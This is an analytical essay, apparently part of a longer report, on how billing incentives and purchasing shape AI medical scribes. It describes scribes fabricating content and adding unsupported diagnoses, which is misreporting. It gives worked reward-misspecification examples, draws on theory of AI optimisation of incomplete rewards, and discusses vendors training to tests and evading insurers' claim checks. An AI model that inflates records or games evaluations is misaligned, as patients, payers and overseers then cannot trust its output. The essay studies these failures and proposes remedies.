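A trial could randomly assign doctors to no scribe, a scribe that only writes the note, or the same scribe with coding prompts. Doctors in all three groups would record their visits with the patients' consent. Expert coders who didn't know which group a visit came from would listen to a sample of recordings, look at the patients' test results, and decide which billing level and diagnoses the facts supported. The researchers would then compare the experts' codes with those on the submitted claims.

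Suppose the experts find that doctors without a scribe bill 50% of their visits at level 4 or 5, and doctors with one bill 58%. These numbers are invented.

| The experts support level 4 or 5 in | Without a scribe | With a scribe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 58% | 58% | Fuller capture |
| Second case | 50% | 50% | Inflation |
| Third case | 50% | 58% | The visits themselves changed |

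In the third case, doctors might be using the attention they've freed up to deal with more problems. The software might also be prompting them to say things aloud, such as "we'll keep an eye on your kidneys". To tell these apart, the experts would need to check whether the doctor did anything about the kidneys afterwards. Random assignment rules out sicker patients as an explanation, because it makes the groups' patients similar on average.

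The researchers should also count overcoded and undercoded visits separately. If a scribe pushed the codes for five visits in a hundred too high and left five others too low, the totals would match even though ten bills were wrong.

In an older study by Saul Weiner and colleagues that used hidden recorders, physicians' notes overstated the visit level far more often than they understated it. Those physicians had no AI and worked under rules that rewarded writing up examinations, but their notes give little reason to assume that undercoding was the main problem.

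The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 56.5% of visits, about what the UCSF result implies, researchers would need some 930 visits in each group. In practice they would need several times that many, because visits to the same doctor resemble one another. Claims would supply the billing data cheaply, and the experts would have to listen to only a sample of the visits.

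Hospitals could run an even simpler test of chart-searching software. The program would search every patient's record but show coders its suggestions for only half the stays, chosen at random. Any difference in billing between the two halves would be due to the suggestions, regardless of any existing trend at the hospital. Clinicians who didn't know which half a stay belonged to could check the added diagnoses against accepted criteria, such as two low eGFR results at least three months apart.

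## How money and purchasing shape what the model is rewarded for

A hospital can see within months whether a scribe has raised its revenue, because the figures are already in its billing system. It has to pay people to check whether the notes are accurate, and they need recordings that the hospital may have deleted. This makes it easier to judge a scribe by revenue than by accuracy, even for a hospital that cares more about accuracy.

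### Paying for what somebody can measure

The classic analysis of this problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), examines how an employer should pay a worker when some parts of the job are hard to measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

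In one version of the model, a builder renovating a house splits his effort between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and taking care over the details, which she can't. She pays him a fixed sum plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The assumptions are that careless work is worthless to her even if it is finished on time, that the builder finds an hour of either kind of effort equally burdensome, and that he will do a reasonable day's work without a bonus.

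Under these assumptions, the best bonus is zero. If α is positive, the builder earns more by spending all his hours on the task that earns the bonus, and the owner gets work that is on time but worthless. If α = 0, he has no reason to prefer either task, so he will divide his day as she asks.

The result holds only when the tasks compete for effort. If doing one makes the other easier, the best bonus for the measured task in the model is larger. Coding and accuracy sometimes help each other. Noting that the woman with diabetes skipped tablets because of their cost helps the next doctor and also supports a code. But writing "chronic kidney disease" after one low eGFR helps only with billing.

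The result applies more directly to the people who build a language model than to the model itself, because the model doesn't get tired. A vendor has a limited number of engineers. If hospitals renew contracts because revenue went up, the vendor has a reason to assign engineers to billing codes, leaving fewer to train the model to keep words like "possibly" that express a doctor's uncertainty.

### Rewards that leave something out

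*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying a reward for an AI system as closely related to the employer's problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled the AI version mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives the AI a reward that covers only *J* of the features, where *J* is less than *L*, and the AI raises that reward as far as it can.

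Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every feature missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If such a feature were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the reward includes.

The limited resource in a note might be the reader's patience. Suppose a doctor will read 20 lines, of which *b* support the bill and *c* help the next doctor, and the note's real value is √*b* + √*c*. This invented formula assumes that the first few lines of each kind matter most. A note with 5 billing lines and 15 clinical ones is worth 6.1. If the reward counts only billing lines, training might first move the note to 10 of each, which is worth 6.3, and then to 20 billing lines and no clinical ones, which is worth 4.5. A vendor that checked halfway through training would conclude that the reward was working.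 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their example of a system that recommends content to users.

Their second theorem is more alarming because it gives conditions under which harm to the person has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature missing from the reward must be able to get bad enough to cause that much harm. The 20-line note doesn't meet the last condition, because the number of clinical lines can't fall below zero. So the theory gives good reason to expect that notes will neglect whatever the reward omits, but weaker reason to expect unlimited harm.

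Real vendors presumably give accuracy some weight, and the two theorems don't cover features that a reward includes but undervalues. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework to an AI whose values include every attribute people care about, and still finds conditions under which optimising those values is catastrophic for people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an AI at that step permanently, if the real goal has a larger reward but takes much longer to reach again. Billing codes are an intermediate step, since their purpose is to pay for care. Neither paper shows that these outcomes are typical.

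### A weight of one-seventh

A simple example shows how little weight on billing it can take. Suppose a developer scores each draft by

*R* = (1 − *w*) × fidelity + *w* × coding value

where fidelity measures how well the visit and the record support the draft, coding value measures what its codes would earn, and *w* is the weight on coding. Note A keeps "eGFR 55, repeat". Note B adds a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease based on that one value. The scores are invented.

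| | Fidelity | Coding value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 − 0.35*w* |
| Note B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

B wins when 0.35*w* is greater than 0.05, which happens when *w* is above 1/7, or about 14%. At that threshold, fidelity has six times the weight of coding, so a developer could truthfully describe the product as putting accuracy first, even though any more weight on coding would make the false diagnosis win.

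Fidelity falls so little because it averages over the whole note. If fidelity is the share of supported statements, one false diagnosis lowers it by about 0.05 in a note of 20 statements but only about 0.02 in a note of 40. With the longer note, B scores higher once *w* passes about 0.07. Padding a note with true but trivial statements therefore reduces the penalty for a false diagnosis.

The developer could avoid this by rejecting any draft with an unsupported diagnosis, whatever its other scores. B could not then win at any value of *w*, provided the software could tell that the diagnosis was unsupported.

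### Nobody has to intend it

A vendor can get the same result without training a model on revenue. Suppose it tries five prompts, drops any whose notes score below 0.85 for fidelity, and keeps the one that brings in the most money. Notes A and B both pass, so the vendor chooses the prompt that produces B. Above the threshold, fidelity doesn't affect the choice, so *w* is in effect 1. A hospital does much the same if it shortlists scribes that clinicians find acceptable and then buys the one with the best revenue figures.

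Each person in this process could be acting sensibly. The engineer may think the winning prompt records conditions that doctors used to forget, and sometimes it does. The finance director sees only that revenue rose and clinicians didn't complain. If the vendor later trains a new model on notes that the hospital's doctors approved and signed, the model will learn the winning prompt's style.

Vendors openly market scribes as a way to increase revenue. Dai and colleagues point to Ambience's July 2025 funding announcement, which described a platform for "documentation, coding, and clinical documentation integrity" that "drives revenue-cycle performance". Earlier marketing had stressed saving doctors' time. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the change to competition. Doximity, an online network for doctors, gives its members a free scribe, so a company that charges for one has to offer more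 than a transcript and a summary. Buyers measure revenue too, and at the Cleveland Clinic, billing staff helped choose how to measure the scribe's value.

The claim that these pressures have made notes less faithful is only an inference. In the one detailed account of a vendor's coding reward, Ambience describes scoring a model on its agreement with expert coders, which penalises unsupported codes as well as missed ones. To test the inference, a researcher would need successive versions of one scribe, the vendor's reasons for each change, and a fixed set of recordings. Vendors have the versions and the reasons but little incentive to share them.

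### Ontario's approved scribes

The best public record of what a buyer rewarded comes from Canada. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose 20 vendors from which doctors and hospitals can buy scribes. Vendors first declared that they met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points.

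| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Format of notes, including multiple speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |

Accuracy counted for 4% of the points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion, so a company that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have passed with 407.

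To judge accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. Notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors. Twelve vendors' notes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine vendors' notes contained fabrications, including blood tests nobody had ordered and the statement "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen vendors' notes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of those missed them in both.

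These figures count vendors, not notes, and each vendor was tested on only two recordings, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate for ordinary use. The products may have been worse than their test results. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that nobody had edited them, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

Will Falk, a consultant cited by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the evaluation took place several years ago and that newer systems are better. The approved list took effect only in April 2025, so the tests may be more recent than he suggests, though models have improved since. His objection matters for anyone choosing a scribe today, but it doesn't justify the scoring scheme, which would have given a perfectly accurate product only eight points more than the average approved one.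 A vendor could gain as many points by earning another 5% of the marks for its presence in Ontario.

A group of Ontario doctors who use AI scribes responded to the audit in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*. They argue that Supply Ontario's reliance on what vendors said about themselves was a bigger problem than the fabrications that made headlines. The audit supports them. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside security audit or certification, and the agency asked vendors to describe their controls against bias but not to provide test results.

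Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. That defence is weak for accuracy, because the mandatory stage relied on vendors' own declarations. The agency did agree to require bias test results, to consider live demonstrations, and to set minimum scores in future "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized". That stated purpose does not mention accuracy. If the agency required the same 70% for accuracy that it required overall, vendors would need 14 points out of 20, and the average approved vendor had 12.

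Billing revenue played no visible part in this scoring. The scoring gave more weight to being a local company than to accuracy, and a government may have good reasons to support local companies. But whatever the reasons, a developer that loses a contract learns to invest in what the scoring rewards, and in Ontario opening a Toronto office was a better investment than making notes more accurate.

### When the payment rule changed

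According to LaPointe, companies that sell billing software blame the American payment system rather than AI. If payment shapes notes that strongly, changing the payment rule should change the notes. The United States tried this in 2021.

A doctor's note once had to include set numbers of items from the patient's history and examination to justify a given visit level. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* explains that this requirement ended for office visits on 1 January 2021. Doctors now justify the level of those visits by either time or the complexity of their decisions. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* reports a similar change for emergency departments in January 2023. One of the aims was to shorten notes.

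Clinicians immediately began billing fewer visits at level 3 and more at levels 4 and 5. Nate Apathy describes this shift in an article for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, based on a study of more than 300,000 clinicians that he and his colleagues published in 2022. Dermatologists increased the share of visits they billed at level 4 from 22% to 34%. Note length and the time clinicians spent in the record software did not change.

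Clinicians had two years to adjust to coding changes meant to reduce documentation, but their notes got longer on average. Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023), in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, looked at 1.7 billion outpatient notes in Epic's software from May 2020 to April 2023. Average length rose by 8.1%, from 4,628 characters to 5,002, while the time spent on each note fell from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. Organisations whose notes got longer had increased their use of copy and paste. About 40% of clinicians, in a wide range of specialties, did shorten their notes, so shorter notes were possible.

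The new rule itself made higher levels easier to bill, so the jump doesn't show that doctors began exaggerating. Patients didn't suddenly become more complicated either, because the skin conditions dermatologists treat can't have changed much between December and January. Billing codes change within weeks of a new payment rule, but the text of the notes hardly changes, even when nobody pays for the extra length any more.

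That second finding is discouraging for developers because ending a payment incentive doesn't remove its traces from the notes that models learn from. Someone still has to choose better examples or add a penalty for padding.

### Scribes in England and Spain

England and Spain don't price office visits by the American visit levels, so scribes there roughly show which problems remain without that incentive. In the English pilot, Cresswell and colleagues found that drafts were sometimes generic, lost the doctor's personal tone, and reinforced defensive documentation (notes written to protect the clinician). American doctors have similar complaints, so visit billing can't be the whole explanation. Fear of complaints and lawsuits probably accounts for some of it.

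Purchasing still shapes what AI scribes in England do. Cresswell and colleagues report that vendors market aggressively to clinicians, sometimes offering free use to build support before a health service organisation decides what to buy. A vendor that wins contracts this way has more reason to please the doctor than to find extra codes. Payments in England also depend partly on recorded diagnoses and activity. Dai and colleagues give primary care funding as an example, but think the amounts at stake may be smaller.

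A much larger study, *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026), examined a scribe that the hospital group Quirónsalud built for itself. Doctors used it in 2.34 million visits between September 2024 and December 2025, about a fifth of the total. Visits averaged 15.01 minutes with the scribe and 14.65 without it. The study focused on adoption, visit length, clinicians' experience, and how closely drafts matched the notes doctors approved, whereas an American vendor's case study would probably have included revenue.

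Agreement between the draft and the approved text averaged about 89%, but this is a poor measure of accuracy. The software converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. A draft that a doctor signs without reading therefore gets a perfect score even if it contains errors. Clinicians who answered a survey in July 2025 rated transcription quality at only 5.06 out of 10, up from 4.13 in May. Fewer than one in ten responded to the July survey, so the rating is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit well with drafts being 89% accurate.

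Removing billing from the objective doesn't make fidelity the new objective. The company still has to measure something, and doctors' approval costs almost nothing to collect.

These studies can't show how much American billing changes a note, because the countries differ in many other ways. A vendor that sells in both the United States and England could find out cheaply by running the same 200 recordings through both versions of its product. If the American notes listed more diagnoses, a clinician could check whether the recordings supported the additional ones.

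### The coding arms race

Dai and colleagues explain why a hospital could lose money if it ignores these incentives and buys a scribe that simply writes good notes. When providers using AI scribes bill at higher codes, payers respond with more audits, automatic payment cuts like Cigna's, and lower rates in the next contract. In Medicare Advantage, the government can lower everyone's risk scores to offset the growth. Some of these responses affect even clinics that never changed their coding.

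Suppose many similar clinics each bill $100 a visit, a scribe raises that to $106, and the payer cuts its rates until the average is back at $100. All the figures are invented.

| | Clinic with a scribe | Clinic without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a scribe | | $100 |
| Half have one, before the payer reacts | $106 | $100 |
| Half have one, after the payer cuts rates | $102.91 | $97.09 |
| Everybody has one, after the payer cuts rates | $100 | |

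In the last row, every clinic earns what it did at the start and also has to pay for its scribe. None of them can afford to stop, because a clinic that went back to its old coding would get $94.34. The early adopters did well for a while, and the late ones adopted mainly to avoid a loss. Dai and colleagues worry most about small practices and clinics for poor patients, which may be slow to adopt because of the cost or because they fear breaking billing rules.

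The example assumes that the payer cuts everybody's rates by the same proportion. A payer that could identify and refuse only unsupported codes would not penalize honest clinics, and the race would slow down. The example also treats the extra $6 as worthless. If the scribes are recording care that clinics had always given without billing, the payer's cut returns total spending to its old level but distributes it more accurately.

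Software companies can sell to both practices and insurers. *Flipping the script on payer denials and downcoding* (Ware, 2026), a sponsored article by an executive at the record software company ModMed, promotes AI as a way for practices to fight back against insurers that deny or reduce claims. Each time an insurer's software starts cutting claims with certain patterns, "coding value" in the formula comes to mean the value of codes that get past that software. A scribe tuned on payments will then learn to avoid those patterns, whether or not they have anything to do with the note's accuracy.

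### Which remedies change the objective

The random audio audits that Dai and colleagues propose would change anybody's objective only if the penalty were large enough. Suppose an unsupported diagnosis brings in $30 and auditors check one visit in 100. If the hospital only has to repay the $30, it keeps 99% of the money on average. Adding the diagnosis becomes unprofitable only when the penalty exceeds $3,000 per detected case, assuming the auditors always spot it. Auditors would also need the patient's test results, and the hospital's contract would have to require the scribe to keep its recordings.

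A hospital could also keep coding prompts out of the tool that writes the note. One program would draft the note, rewarded only for fidelity, and a separate program would suggest codes after the doctor had signed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports this arrangement. They recommend that an employer who can divide tasks between two workers give the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to the other, so that a strong incentive for the measured tasks doesn't distract the worker doing the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion. In their model, an AI with an incomplete reward does no damage if it has to leave everything outside the reward unchanged. They consider this hard to enforce in general, but here the hospital would only have to prevent the coding program from editing the note.

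This would set *w* to zero for the drafting model, which no audit does. It wouldn't restrain the coding program, and the hospital would lose some useful reminders during the visit. The change still seems worthwhile, but a hospital that loses a lot of money to undercoding may disagree.

Published accuracy tests would help buyers who want accuracy, and GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) notes that few independent studies exist. But Supply Ontario had test results for every vendor and made those results worth 4% of the points, so publication alone may not change what vendors try to improve. Once a test affects sales, vendors will train for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. To guard against this, a testing body would need to keep its recordings secret, run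 the products itself, and replace the recordings regularly. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep updating an incomplete reward to cover whatever currently matters most. They show that a person who does this can keep gaining from it, as long as the AI doesn't waste resources or change things too fast between updates.

Dai and colleagues also want insurers to make their downcoding criteria transparent and open to appeal. That would be fairer to doctors, but it would also make the criteria easier to game. A scribe can learn to supply whatever words a rule requires. A rule that requires two dated eGFR results at least three months apart is harder to game, because the easiest way to satisfy it is to have a patient who meets the diagnostic criteria.

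Payment reform changes how much money a code brings in. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result points towards a flat fee for each visit, so that a clinic would gain nothing by coding a visit at a higher level. But the clinic would also receive the same fee for a sore throat as for a patient with five illnesses, and some clinics would avoid sicker patients. Paying a fixed amount per member and adjusting it for illness, as Medicare Advantage does, fixes that problem but makes diagnoses valuable again. Cutting every risk score by the same percentage doesn't help much, because after a 10% cut a plan would still gain $90 by adding a diagnosis that was worth $100. Dai and colleagues suggest recalibrating the scores so that payments follow patients' true needs, which would lower the payment for diagnoses that scribes now record in milder cases.

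A more modest reform would be to pay for the scribe directly. Dai and colleagues observe that clinics get no separate payment for these tools, so they rely on fuller coding to cover the subscription. If a scribe costs $200 a month and billing a visit one level higher brings in $25 (both figures are invented), a doctor has to bill eight visits a month at the higher level to break even. An American Medical Association group is advising on how to pay for medical AI, including scribes. If Medicare counted the subscription as a practice expense, a clinic could afford a scribe that never raised a billing code, although it would still earn more with one that did.

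Federal officials have so far said more about the problem than about how to solve it. In a July 2026 paper, GAO called the effect on spending uncertain and asked how agencies and insurers can oversee these tools, but made no recommendations. In September, Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare, told an Oracle conference that AI would be "inflationary" in the short term because it would "turbocharge" the current billing systems, but that long-term savings would make up for it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). His agency sets the prices that make a diagnosis worth adding, so it could change the coding value in every American scribe's objective without regulating the scribes themselves.
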